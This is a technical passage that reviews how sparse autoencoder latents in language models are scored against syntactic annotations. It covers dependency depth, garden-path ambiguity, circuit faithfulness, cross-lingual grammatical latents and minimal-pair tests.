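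A latent also computes something different from the probe. It takes a weighted sum of an activation's numbers and sets low results to zero, whereas the probe computes depth as a sum of 64 squares. In the example above, a latent that pointed along $\mathbf{e}_2$ would fire on "sell" and "and", the words on one branch of the tree. No direction gives the depth of every word in every sentence. Relations have a similar problem when the information lies in the difference between two words' activations, as in the polar probe, because a latent receives only one of them. The single-word classifier's 86% accuracy shows that single activations also carry information about relations, but some of it may exist only in the difference.

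The two methods also weight the components of an activation differently. $B$ can enlarge a component that makes up a tiny part of the activation. Training penalizes an autoencoder for squared error, so leaving that component out adds little to its loss. The dictionaries that Bussmann and colleagues compared left nearly 30% of the variance unexplained, a share more than large enough to contain the syntactic information.

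One could test this by running the probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions and counting the links it still recovers. The probe could also help find relevant latents. When a latent with decoder direction $\mathbf{w}_i$ fires at strength $a$, it moves the token by $a\,B\mathbf{w}_i$ in the probe's space. Latents with large $\lVert B\mathbf{w}_i \rVert$ have the most influence on the distances, so a researcher could check those against relation labels first.

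### How to score depth

A dictionary could represent depth in at least three ways. One latent could fire more strongly the deeper a word is. Several latents could each fire at a single depth. Or a latent could fire on every word beyond a certain depth. The table compares the three for a text in which depths 0 to 4 are equally common. In the last two columns, a latent counts as firing whenever its value is above zero, and "at least this deep" means depth 1 or more, 2 or more, and so on.

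| Latent | Correlation with depth | Best F1 for one depth | Best F1 for "at least this deep" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength equals depth | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Fires only at depth 2 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Fires at depth 3 or more | 0.87 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

A search for depth latents needs more than one score. Correlation suits the graded latent but would entirely miss the latent for depth 2, even though that latent identifies its depth perfectly. F1 for a single depth has the opposite weakness. The score in the last column can't distinguish the graded latent from one that fires on everything except the root.

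Sparsity works against the graded version, because a latent that fires on every word except the root is active on almost every token. But sparsity doesn't rule it out, since dense latents exist.

Depth is easy to confuse with other properties, whatever score is used. Roots are mostly verbs, determiners usually sit below a noun, and long sentences have deeper words. A latent for determiners would therefore correlate with depth. Comparing words with the same part of speech and the same position in sentences of similar length would remove much of this effect.

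A word's depth can also depend on what comes after it. "Chef" has a depth of 1 in "The chef left" and 2 in "The chef's brother left". A left-to-right model might instead track how many clauses or phrases are still open, which it can compute from the words so far. A latent for that count could be useful to the model and still match UD depth poorly.

Probes give some reason to expect weak results. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that probe accuracy fell as the head of a link got deeper. At a depth of 10, the trained probes did no better than plain distances between the raw activations. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared the matrices that probes learned for 13 languages. The more similar two languages' relation matrices were, the better a full parser trained on one tended to work on the other (a correlation of 0.73). The correlation was only 0.62 for depth matrices. The researchers suggest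 that depth may matter less to the parser or that models may represent it less consistently across languages.

### Dictionaries for artificial languages

In an artificial language, the researcher writes the grammar and can work out the depth of every token exactly. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small language models on three such languages:

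- sequences of matched brackets of two types
- arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before its operands
- a fragment of English with six parts of speech, ten words for each, and no agreement or relative clauses

The models had two layers and 128-dimensional activations, and more than 99% of what they generated was grammatical. Menon and colleagues trained autoencoders with 128 to 1,024 latents on the first layer's output. They examined the latents by hand, proposed descriptions, and measured how well each description correlated with the latent's activation.

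In the bracket language, depth is the number of brackets still open. One latent fired on tokens at depth 11 or more, with a correlation of 0.92, in a setting where the average depth was 8.3. Other latents took matching values at an opening bracket and the bracket that closes it, which somewhat resembles a relation between two tokens.

For arithmetic, the natural quantity to track is the number of expressions the sequence still needs. It starts at 1, and a symbol that takes $n$ operands changes it by $n - 1$. An operator with two operands raises it to 2, and a digit then lowers it to 1. Menon and colleagues found a latent that fired when exactly one more expression was needed, with a correlation of 0.97. This is closely analogous to a latent that fires when a verb still needs its object.

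The latents listed for the English fragment include ones for verbs (0.96), adjectives (0.99), adverbs (0.999) and conjunctions (0.93). These are much cleaner than anything in Llama, but the task is also much easier, because each latent only has to recognise the ten words in its part of speech. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) later scored latents for a formal language by their F1 against parts of speech, which allows a more direct comparison with treebank results.

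Whether a dictionary worked at all depended heavily on its training. Menon and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how much of the generated text was still grammatical. The table gives averages across sizes and sparsity levels.

| How sparsity was enforced | What was normalized | Brackets (%) | Arithmetic (%) | English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
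| Fixed number of active latents | Nothing | 49.3 | 99.9 | 92.5 |
| Fixed number of active latents | Inputs | 50.0 | 99.8 | 80.8 |
| Fixed number of active latents | Inputs and decoder directions | 3.5 | 69.1 | 50.1 |
| Fixed number of active latents | Inputs and reconstructions | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Penalty on the sum of values | Nothing | 0.0 | 33.3 | 0.3 |

With the penalty, no form of normalization raised the average above 1.2% for brackets or English. Some individual dictionaries may have done much better than these averages. Still, someone who tried only the wrong settings could have concluded that the models had no latents for depth or part of speech.

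Good correlations also didn't lead to control over the output. Menon and colleagues fixed the "one more expression" latent at zero, at its maximum and at the negative of its maximum, and let the model continue an unfinished expression. If the model relied on that latent, a high value should have made it stop after one more expression. In each of the four examples they print, the model generated the correct number of expressions at every setting. Fixing the adjective latent had almost no effect on which parts of speech the English model produced.

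The model may still use the information. The English dictionary allowed 128 of its 1,024 latents to be active at once, as many as the activation has dimensions, so other latents may have carried the same information. In dictionaries for full-scale language models, some latents have also had clear effects, including on subject-verb agreement.

To encourage latents with effects, Menon and colleagues added a term to the loss. It takes the latents of two tokens from the same sequence, $\mathbf{l}_1$ and $\mathbf{l}_2$, mixes them in a random proportion $\lambda$, and penalizes the difference between the model's output for the mixture and the same mixture of its two outputs. If $g$ stands for the decoder and the rest of the model, the term is the squared error between

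$$g\big(\lambda\,\mathbf{l}_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{l}_2\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda\,g(\mathbf{l}_1) + (1-\lambda)\,g(\mathbf{l}_2)$$

With this term, raising the adjective latent made nouns more likely to come next, as the grammar requires. However, the share of grammatical sentences dropped sharply once the mix of parts of speech changed more than slightly.

The new dictionaries had such latents only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs. Menon and colleagues point out that in this grammar, each of these three always allows the same kinds of next word. What can follow a noun or pronoun depends on its relation, since a subject is followed by a verb or a conjunction, while an object is followed by a conjunction, an adverb or the end of the sentence. The extra term rewards latents with a nearly linear effect on the output, but the model needs attention, which is far from linear, to tell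 subjects from objects. This would explain why the method found no latents for nouns or pronouns.

### Pairs of position and word

Another way to get ground truth is to fix the sentence structure and vary the words. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) uses sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. Its ground truth consists of 159 role-word pairs, such as subject-actor, object-chef and verb-see.

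They use pairs because a plain list of concepts can't represent who did what. "The actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" both contain an actor, a chef, a subject and an object. If the model simply added one direction for each of these, the two sentences would get the same vector. Zhang and McCoy propose that models instead combine a vector $\mathbf{f}$ for each word with a vector $\mathbf{r}$ for its position by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other. They then add up the results:

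$$\mathbf{f}_{\text{actor}} \otimes \mathbf{r}_{\text{subject}} + \mathbf{f}_{\text{see}} \otimes \mathbf{r}_{\text{verb}} + \mathbf{f}_{\text{chef}} \otimes \mathbf{r}_{\text{object}}$$

Swapping the actor and the chef now changes the sum. A further linear step maps it to the size of the model's activation.

Zhang and McCoy trained dictionaries for three language models on the activation at the final full stop, which tends to summarize the sentence. They scored each pair by the probability that its latent is more active on a sentence containing the pair than on one without it, which is essentially the AUC. They trained the supervised dictionaries with an extra loss that tied latents to pairs, and calculated the constructed dictionaries' weights from the word and position vectors instead of training them.

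| Model | Ordinary TopK (%) | Supervised (%) | Constructed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 94.1 | 99.8 | 94.9 |
| OLMo2-13B | 94.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.9 | 99.5 | 99.9 |

The ordinary dictionaries did well without having seen the pairs, but the score is a weak test of whether a latent depends on syntactic position. A latent that fires equally on every sentence containing "actor", whether as subject or object, would fire on all the subject-actor sentences and only about one in 77 of the others. It would therefore score about 99% for subject-actor if the comparison sentences are a random sample. Its precision would be about one half. A stricter test would compare only sentences that contain "actor", as subject in some and object in others.

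The models distinguish subjects from objects. Zhang and McCoy's linear probes identified both with high accuracy from the same full-stop activations, which would be impossible if those activations encoded only which words had occurred. The success of the constructed dictionaries also suggests that the directions for subject-actor and subject-chef share a component, which scoring each latent separately would not reveal.

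Noun-position pairs are impractical as labels for natural text, because 10,000 nouns and three positions would give 30,000 pairs, most of them too rare to score. But the problem that pairs solve comes from representing a whole sentence in one activation. At the token "actor", a general subject latent and a latent for "actor" could fire together without any confusion about which word is the subject. A treebank can be used to look for such a subject latent directly, since it identifies nouns that occur both as subjects and as objects. A latent can be chosen on some of these nouns, then tested on the rest to see whether it fires when they are subjects and not when they are objects.

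## Ambiguous words and unfinished sentences

"Drink" is a verb in "they drink" and a noun in "the drink". A latent that follows grammar should distinguish the two, while one that follows spelling will fire on both or on neither. But this test is only fair if the words that determine the tag come before the tagged word. Annotators read the whole sentence before they label a word, whereas a left-to-right model has only the words up to that point, which sometimes aren't enough to determine the correct label.

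### Scoring words with more than one tag

Words with only one possible tag can't show whether a latent responds to grammar or spelling, and they make up most of a text. *A Flexible POS tagger Using an Automatically Acquired Language Model* describes a 1997 tagger that was right on 97.45% of all words but only 92.98% of ambiguous ones. If all its errors were on ambiguous words, those words made up about 36% of the text. Giving every word its most common tag was right 90% of the time in the experiment described earlier. With the same share of ambiguous words, that method would have been right on only about 72% of them.

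To score a latent on ambiguous words alone, one can compare its behaviour on different uses of the same word. For latent $i$, word type $v$ and tag $c$, the difference is

$$\Delta_i(v, c) = P(\text{fires} \mid v \text{ with tag } c) - P(\text{fires} \mid v \text{ with another tag})$$

Suppose "drink" occurs 60 times as a verb and 40 times as a noun.

| Latent | Fires on verb uses | Fires on noun uses | Precision for verbs | Recall for verbs | Difference |
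|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "drink" | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Verbs | 54 | 4 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The latent for the word has perfect recall and fairly good precision, but the difference shows that it ignores the tag. Averaging the difference over many word types keeps a few common words from dominating the result. Words with a very rare second tag are best left out, because a few annotation errors could outnumber the tag's real uses.

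*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) uses a similar design for meaning. It pairs sentences that contain the same word, such as "space" in "outer space" and "the space between his teeth", and labels each pair by whether the word means the same thing in both. Labeling the pairs by whether the word has the same treebank tag would test grammar instead.

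In Bondielli and colleagues' work, noun and verb latents overlap on words like "drink", but the researchers don't score ambiguous words separately. They suggest using larger controlled datasets to study how lexical ambiguity affects the latents. These datasets should also vary the neighbouring words, because a latent that fires on any word after "the" would separate "the drink" from "they drink" without representing nouns. Including phrases like "the cold drink" would reveal this, since the latent would fire on "cold" and miss the noun.

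For some ambiguous words, the preceding words don't determine the part of speech. "That" is a pronoun in "I know that", a determiner in "I know that fish" and a subordinating conjunction in "I know that fish swim". A left-to-right model has the same activation at "that" in all three, so every latent has the same value. The same problem arises with "her", which the Penn Treebank tags as a personal pronoun in "I saw her" and a possessive pronoun in "I saw her brother". UD tags both as pronouns but gives them different relations. A low score on these words is weak evidence about whether a latent follows grammar.

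### When the label depends on later words

The same problem affects dependency relations. In "The chef's brother left", "chef" could be the subject until "'s" marks it as a possessor. In "After the politician signed the bill", "bill" is the object of "signed" if the sentence continues with ", she left", but the subject of the next clause if it continues with "was popular". The table shows the UD labels in each case.

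| Continuation | Relation of "bill" | Head of "bill" | Depth of "bill" | Last word of the "after" clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ", she left." | Object | signed | 2 | bill |
| "was popular." | Subject | popular | 1 | signed |

"Bill" is a noun in both sentences, so a noun latent can match the annotation in both. An object latent has the same value at "bill" each time, but the object annotation differs, so the latent must be wrong in one of the sentences. The same is true of latents for subjects, depth and the ends of clauses.

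The version with "was popular" is a garden-path sentence, meaning that its beginning leads readers to expect one structure and a later word shows that another is correct. Psycholinguists have studied three types in particular:

- In "After the politician signed the bill was popular", "signed" seems to have an object but has none. The usual name is NP/Z, for "noun phrase" or "zero".
- In "The guitarist knew the song was too long", "the song" seems to be the object of "knew" but is the subject of a new clause. This is NP/S, for "noun phrase" or "sentence".
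- In "The woman brought the mail was happy", "brought" seems to be the main verb but means "who was brought". This is MV/RR, for "main verb" or "reduced relative clause".

Earlier words can make one reading more likely or rule it out. Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, tested this on four older neural language models with sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle". In all four models, the surprisal of "took off" (its negative log probability) was higher without a comma after "scratched" than with one, so the models had treated "the vet" as a likely object of "scratched".

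Replacing "scratched" with "struggled", which can't take an object, should remove the ambiguity. But only the two models trained on the most text showed a clearly smaller effect with verbs like "struggled". So earlier words can give a linguist enough information to assign a label even when a model doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

### Latents that favour one reading

In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) looked for the latents behind a model's preference for one reading. They started from 72 garden-path sentences, 24 of each type, and wrote two unambiguous versions of each. In the example, they replaced "signed" with "rejected", which requires an object, or with "arrived", which can't take one. They studied Pythia-70m, with 32,768 latents in each dictionary, and Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384.

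Hanna and Mueller measured a model's preference by comparing the probabilities of two next tokens. In the NP/Z fragment "After the politician signed the bill", a comma fits the object reading and "was" fits the subject reading. For NP/S and MV/RR sentences, they used a full stop instead of the comma. Both models favoured the object reading for NP/Z and the new-clause reading for NP/S. They dropped the MV/RR sentences because neither token was likely to come next.

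Two tokens give only a rough measure. "The guitarist knew the song" can also continue with "well" or "by heart", which fit the object reading but don't count towards it. Aina and Linzen (2021), in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, instead sampled whole completions from GPT-2 for similar NP/S sentences, and only 27% had the new-clause reading. The models and sentences differ, but the choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement.

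To find the relevant latents, Hanna and Mueller estimated how much the preference $m$, the difference between the two probabilities, would change if they set each latent to zero. For a latent with activation $a$, the estimate is

$$\text{effect} \approx a \times \left(\text{average of } \frac{\partial m}{\partial a} \text{ at values between } 0 \text{ and } a\right)$$

The latents with effects above a threshold form a circuit, a part of the model that might account for the behaviour. To check whether it does, they computed its faithfulness:

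$$F = \text{average of } \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $m_{\text{full}}$ is the full model's preference, $m_{\text{circuit}}$ is the preference with only the circuit's latents active, and $m_{\text{none}}$ is the preference with no latents active. For this step, they measured preference with the model's raw scores instead of probabilities.

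| Model | Type | Latents in circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | NP/Z | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70m | NP/S | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | NP/Z | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 2B | NP/S | 179 | 0.07 |

A circuit that fully explained the preference would have a faithfulness of 1. The value of 0.20 means the circuit reproduces a fifth of the preference. The value of 3.48 means the circuit's preference is about three and a half times as strong as the full model's, probably because the circuit leaves out many latents that push the other way. These values are for circuits that include every latent in the earliest layers, even those below the threshold. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of latents in Pythia and thousands in Gemma, so the circuits contain only some of the latents involved.

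Most latents in Pythia's circuits respond to a single word, such as "the". Some in the later layers seem to respond to syntax.

| Latent | Layer | Where it fires most strongly |
|---|---|---|
| 835 | 3 | Subjects of clauses that complete a verb, as in "know the **song** was too long" |
| 8505 | 4 | Objects and nouns after prepositions |
| 14907 | 4 | Words where a subordinate clause could end |

Hanna and Mueller based these descriptions on each latent's strongest examples and didn't report precision or recall. Even a latent that fit its description perfectly could score badly against UD labels. If latent 8505 fired on exactly the direct objects and objects of prepositions in the Penn Treebank test data described earlier, its precision for direct objects would be 0.29.

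They wrote the descriptions by hand because they found that language models annotated syntactic features poorly. In their early experiments, automatic descriptions tended to mention shared words or meanings and miss grammatical patterns. Newer models may do better than those available in 2024. A treebank could test either kind of description.

### Both readings at once

Hanna and Mueller ran Pythia on the ambiguous sentences and recorded the latents they had linked to each reading. The average activation was between 0.27 and 0.41 for both groups of latents and both sentence types. On average, more than half of each group was active, so at least some sentences must have activated latents from both groups.

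They also trained probes on Penn Treebank parses. Each probe takes the activations of two words and gives the probabilities that the first depends on the second, that the second depends on the first, and that neither depends on the other. A dependency between "signed" and "bill" means the object reading. The probes favoured the object reading for NP/Z and the new-clause reading for NP/S, matching the next-token probabilities. In every layer but the last, where the probes worked badly, they also gave moderate probability to the other reading. But they usually gave some probability to the wrong reading in the unambiguous versions too, so this is only weak evidence that the model represents both readings.

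The probes and the circuits rely on some of the same latents. Hanna and Mueller ranked the latents in each layer by their effect on the probe and took the highest-ranked ones, as many as the circuit had in that layer. In layers 3 and 4, these included 35% to 45% of the circuit's latents.

To test whether the latents affect the output, they tried to reverse which next token was more likely. For NP/Z sentences, they set the subject latents to 2.0 and the object latents to zero at the final noun. They also set the clause-end latents to 2.0 at the verb and to zero at the noun. This made "was" more likely than the comma in Pythia. For NP/S sentences, they raised the object latents and turned off the subject latents and the latents for verbs that introduce a clause, which made the full stop more likely than "was". Changing the same number of random latents had almost no effect. The results held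 on about 7,950 further sentences of each type.

The latents therefore influence the choice between readings, but a value of 2.0 is about five to seven times the average activations reported above. The interventions also reversed Gemma's preferences, though for NP/S the full stop's probability rose only to 0.004, and most of the probability probably went to other words.

Keeping both readings can help a model predict the next word. If $s$ stands for a possible parse of the words so far, then

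$$P(\text{next word} \mid \text{prefix}) = \sum_s P(\text{next word} \mid s, \text{prefix})\; P(s \mid \text{prefix})$$

Suppose the object reading of "bill" has a probability of 0.8, and "was" has a probability of 0.001 under that reading and 0.2 under the subject reading. The overall probability of "was" is then about 0.041. A model that kept only the object reading would give "was" a probability of 0.001.

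People may keep fewer interpretations of a sentence in mind at once than language models do. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) tests whether this explains why people slow down so much on garden-path sentences. In one experiment it cites, people took over 300 milliseconds longer to read the words that revealed the structure of a main-verb/reduced-relative (MV/RR) sentence. GPT-2's surprisal predicted a slowdown of only about 8 milliseconds.

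Timkey and colleagues used models that build explicit parses and varied how many parses each model could keep, from 1 to 1,000. Keeping fewer parses increased the predicted slowdown, but it remained far smaller than the slowdown in human readers, even when they removed every correct parse. Human reading times thus seem to reflect more than how likely each interpretation was, which makes them a poor source of labels for latents.

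### After the ambiguity is resolved

A model might also use its earlier syntactic latents once it has read the whole sentence. To test this, Hanna and Mueller asked Gemma questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" after "The boy fed the chicken smiled", where the correct answer is no. Gemma answered 83.3% of the NP/S questions and 70.9% of the NP/Z questions correctly. But the circuits for answering shared no latents with those for predicting the next word for NP/S, and only 0.2% for NP/Z. The main latents for answering were unrelated to either parse, and many simply pushed the model towards "yes" or "no".

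*When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) compares people's and language models' answers to comprehension questions about garden-path sentences. Within a model family, stronger models tended to behave more like people. Similar answers don't show that the models use syntax the way people do, since Gemma got most of its answers right while barely using its syntactic latents.

The dictionary itself may lose some of the context. An ordinary sparse autoencoder reconstructs each token's activation separately. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that this amounts to assuming that the latents at different tokens are independent. In the language models they studied, the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in an activation. Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts:

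$$\mathbf{x}_t \approx \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}_t^{\text{predictable}} + \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}_t^{\text{new}}$$

An attention step computes the predictable part of the current activation from earlier ones, using the current activation to determine which earlier ones matter. A sparse code then represents the rest.

They tried this on "The old man the boat", where "the old" is the subject and "man" is a verb meaning "operate". Clustering the words by their ordinary latents gave the misleading parse, with "man" as a noun, while clustering them by the predictable part gave the correct one. They then measured how similar the codes for the subject, verb and object were in 50 such sentences and in 50 controls like "The sailors man the boat". The similarities were nearly the same for both kinds of sentence with the predictable part, but varied a lot with ordinary latents.

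Lubana and colleagues conclude that the predictable part captures the correct parse. But Gemma's activation at "man" is the same in "The old man the boat" and "The old man sat", so no code computed from it and earlier activations can show that "man" is a verb in the first sentence. Only the codes for "the boat" can reflect the correct parse. The steady similarities may also have a simpler cause. The predictable part mostly follows the slowly changing part of the activations, and a code that barely changed from word to word would give steady similarities whatever the syntax.

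The predictable part isn't sparse either, so it has no individual latents to match with labels. Ordinary dictionaries also keep some of this information, as the subject and object latents in Pythia show.

### Labels that fit what the model has read

Latent 14907 shows why the choice of label matters. In "After the politician signed the bill in the garden, she left", the first clause could have ended at "signed", "bill" or "garden". A latent for possible clause ends should fire on all three. A treebank marks only "garden" as the end, so the latent would have a recall of 1 but a precision of one third, even though each activation was correct given the words up to that point.

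One remedy is to score a word at a later token, once its label is clear from the sentence. For "bill", that token could be "was". But a latent that fires on "was" because the noun before it is a subject is different from one that fires on subjects. In a long sentence, it may also be unclear which noun the latent's activation corresponds to.

The right delay varies too. In the sentence about the dog and the vet, the verb that shows "vet" is a subject comes five words later. Even then, a model may not fully adopt the correct reading. Given "As the couple danced the tango began", GPT-2 produced ", the paparazzi swooned", as if the first clause were still unfinished. Aina and Linzen estimate that this happened in 25% of its completions of such NP/Z sentences. A latent can also stay active too long. When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts, some latents that fired on one text kept firing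 in later ones.

A second remedy is to compute the label from the prefix, the words up to and including the one being scored. The label can then be a set of possibilities. *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning*, a 1998 tagging study, used sets such as "verb or noun" for words that a left-to-right tagger had not yet reached. Similarly, "bill" could be labeled "subject or object", and both a subject latent and an object latent would count as correct.

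Sets of possible labels can be too permissive, however. Almost any noun could turn out to be a possessor, as in "the bill's author", so a possessor latent could fire on every noun and rarely be marked wrong. Prefixes that rule out a reading can help catch this. For example, an object latent should fire on "bill" after "signed" but not after "arrived".

Graded labels avoid this problem by giving each possibility a probability. Suppose a text has 100 nouns and, based on the prefix, 60 have a 0.9 probability of being an object, 20 have a probability of 0.5 and 20 have a probability of 0.1. We would expect 66 to be objects. The table compares three latents that use only this information.

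| The latent fires on nouns with | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probability of 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| A probability of at least 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Any probability | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Even with error-free annotation, no latent in a left-to-right model could be expected to score above 0.88 here. For ordinary scores, graded labels are mainly useful for finding this ceiling. Replacing each yes-or-no label with its probability doesn't raise a latent's expected precision, which is already the average of those probabilities over the tokens it fires on. Graded labels also help answer the earlier question of whether an object latent fires more strongly when an object is more likely.

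Aina and Linzen's method could supply these probabilities. They sampled 100 completions of each prefix, parsed them automatically and counted the readings. For NP/Z prefixes like "Even though the band left the party", the average probability of the subject reading was 0.03 for GPT-2. For prefixes like "Mary thinks that the pants suit", which can continue with "is pretty" or "me well", the average probability of the verb reading was about 0.4, with large differences between prefixes. The automatic labels matched a linguist's for 91% to 99% of the completions checked, depending on the type of ambiguity.

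With 100 completions, a probability of 0.4 has a sampling error of about 0.05. Sampling that many for every token in GUM would take about 25 million completions, so the method is more practical for selected words. If the completions come from the model under study, the labels also reflect that model's predictions and are no longer an independent standard. They can show whether a latent is consistent with the rest of the model, but not whether the model is correct.

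A parser trained on treebanks offers more independence. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (Zhou, Stanojević and Hale, 2026) trained one on English treebanks, including GUM and EWT, while hiding all words after a random point in each sentence. Given any prefix, the parser assigns a probability to every possible tree. Summing the probabilities of the trees in which "bill" depends on "signed" would give a graded label for the object reading.

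Zhou and colleagues built the parser to measure how much each new word changes these probabilities. If $q$ is the distribution over trees before the word and $p$ the distribution after it, the change is

$$\text{change} = \frac{\log\Big(\sum_{\text{trees } s} p(s)^{\alpha} \,/\, q(s)^{\alpha-1}\Big)}{\alpha - 1}$$

where a larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the most likely trees. In "The old man the boat", suppose the parser gives a probability of 0.95 to "man" being a noun and 0.05 to its being a verb, and the next word, "the", reverses these. With $\alpha = 2$ and natural logarithms, the change is about 2.9. A word that left the probabilities as they were would score zero. The measure could therefore also help find the later token at which to score an ambiguous word.

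The parser would need changes before it could label text for this purpose. It replaces each hidden word with a mask, so its input shows how many words are left, which a left-to-right model's input doesn't. It also uses Surface-Syntactic UD, so it would attach the subject "bill" to "was" instead of "popular". Its measure of change correctly ranked the three types of garden-path sentence by how much they slow readers, with NP/S the easiest and MV/RR the hardest. But it was no better than simpler measures at predicting which sentences of the same type were harder, so its probabilities for individual words would need checking, perhaps against sampled completions.

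## Number, gender and tense across languages, and tests by intervention

UD also labels words for number, gender, tense and case, which allows a stricter test than parts of speech do. A latent that fires on English plurals might only be responding to a final "-s". One that stands for plural number should also fire on "children", on Turkish "hemşireler" (nurses), and on "Schauspieler" in German "die Schauspieler" (the actors), where only the article shows that the noun is plural. And if the model uses that latent, changing its value should change the grammar of the model's output. The part-of-speech study of Llama 3 8B did not include a test of this kind.

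### Latents shared between languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used UD sentences in 23 languages. They compared Llama 3 8B, whose training text was over 90% English, with Aya-23-8B, which was built for those 23 languages. For each model, they trained a dictionary of about 33,000 latents on the middle-layer activations.

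They didn't score latents word by word. For each property in each language, such as past tense in French, they added up the activations of all the tokens in a sentence and trained a probe to predict whether the property was present. They then estimated how much each latent contributed to the probe's output and kept the 32 with the largest effects. If $A$ is the list for past tense in French and $B$ the list for past tense in Turkish, the overlap is

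$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap was as high as 50%, or about 21 latents in common between two lists of 32. Two random lists would share 0.03 latents on average. Latent 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Overlap was higher for properties that more languages mark, such as number, and was mostly similar in the two models.

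Adding up activations could exaggerate the overlap. Long sentences have larger sums and are more likely to contain any given property, so a latent that fired on every token could help every probe. If such latents explained the overlap, the lists for different properties would also be nearly the same, but they overlapped by only 13.9% on average. The overlap was 40.6% for singular number and masculine gender, which Brinkmann and colleagues attribute to words like French "il" (he) that mark both. Labelling whole sentences probably also contributes, since a sentence with a masculine word usually has a singular word too.

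The dictionaries' training text is a more serious concern. It was mostly English, so training did little to favor latents for grammar that only Turkish or Hebrew has. A dictionary trained on equal amounts of each language might contain more language-specific latents.

To test how much the probes relied on shared latents, the researchers removed every latent listed for at least two languages. For Llama, the probes' average performance fell to 61%, which the researchers describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these latents lowered it almost as much, to 64%. The probes therefore depend mostly on a small set of latents shared by many languages, not just on those common to close relatives like French and Spanish.

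This experiment changes the input to a probe, not the text that Llama writes. The researchers had chosen the latents for their influence on those probes, so some loss was to be expected. They compared this loss with the effect of removing language-specific latents. But a latent that ranks in the top 32 in several languages probably has a stronger effect in each of them, so a fair comparison would match the two groups in strength as well as number.

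### Changing the grammar of a translation

Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also intervened while the models were translating. They used short English, French, German and Turkish texts that required a particular tense, number or gender. For example, "The parents near the cars" requires "were", while "The parent near the cars" requires "was". At each step, they set one latent at the last token to a multiple of the highest value they had recorded for it. They then gave the finished translation back to the model, without any intervention, and checked whether the probe's prediction for that property had changed.

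Editing a single latent often changed the targeted property, for instance by replacing a masculine pronoun with a feminine one, but for some properties it often failed. The edits rarely affected the outputs of probes for other properties, which suggests they did not simply garble the translation, since that would probably have changed several at once.

These results don't show what a typical latent does, because Brinkmann and colleagues hand-picked the latent for each property whose activations were easiest to interpret, then tried several multiples to find the one that worked best. On more natural sentences, they had to adjust the values separately for each property and language, and some translations still failed. They also noticed that some latents with a large effect on a probe had no similar effect on the model's writing.

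### Minimal pairs in place of corpus labels

A treebank shows which properties occur together in real text, but it can't vary one property while holding the others constant. Past tense is common in stories, for example, so a latent for narrative could score fairly well as a latent for past tense. Researchers can rule this out with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the property of interest.

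In *TenseLoC*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2025) extracted simple clauses from UD treebanks in eight languages and used software to put each one in the past, present and future, as in "We lacked", "We lack" and "We will lack sufficient information". The tense labels therefore came from the software rather than the treebanks. They also made versions with words like "yesterday" and "tomorrow" to check whether a result depended on those cues.

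Tumurchuluun and colleagues recorded Llama 3.1 8B's latents at the main verb. The future sentences formed a tight cluster, while past and present overlapped. They attribute this to "will", which is the same in all the English future sentences here. A latent that fired on any verb after "will" would separate these future sentences perfectly, but it would miss "is going to lack". The sentences control for topic but express the future in only one way.

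Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaLens*, covered far more properties, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, with 50 pairs for each. People wrote five pairs per property, a language model expanded them to 50, and people then edited and reviewed the results. To score a latent, Jing and colleagues set a threshold for firing and calculated two probabilities, which they call sufficiency and necessity:

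$$\text{PS} = P(\text{fires with the property} \mid \text{silent without it})$$

$$\text{PN} = P(\text{silent without the property} \mid \text{fires with it})$$

Suppose a latent fires only on the past-tense sentence in 36 of 50 pairs, only on the other sentence in 1, on both in 4 and on neither in 9. It does not fire on the other sentence in 45 pairs, and in 36 of those it fires on the past-tense sentence, so PS is 0.80. It fires on the past-tense sentence in 40 pairs, and in 36 of those it does not fire on the other sentence, so PN is 0.90. Jing and colleagues combine PS and PN as F1 combines precision and recall, which gives 0.85.

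This combined score averaged 0.75 on English morphology and 0.64 on Chinese for the latents the researchers selected. These averages are probably too high, because they seem to come from the same pairs the researchers used to select the latents. In a separate, more convincing check, the past-tense latent fired on all 80 past-tense sentences and on none of the 320 test sentences with the suffixes "-er", "-ing", "-less" or "-ness". A harder test would include words like "tired", which end in "-ed" without being past-tense verbs.

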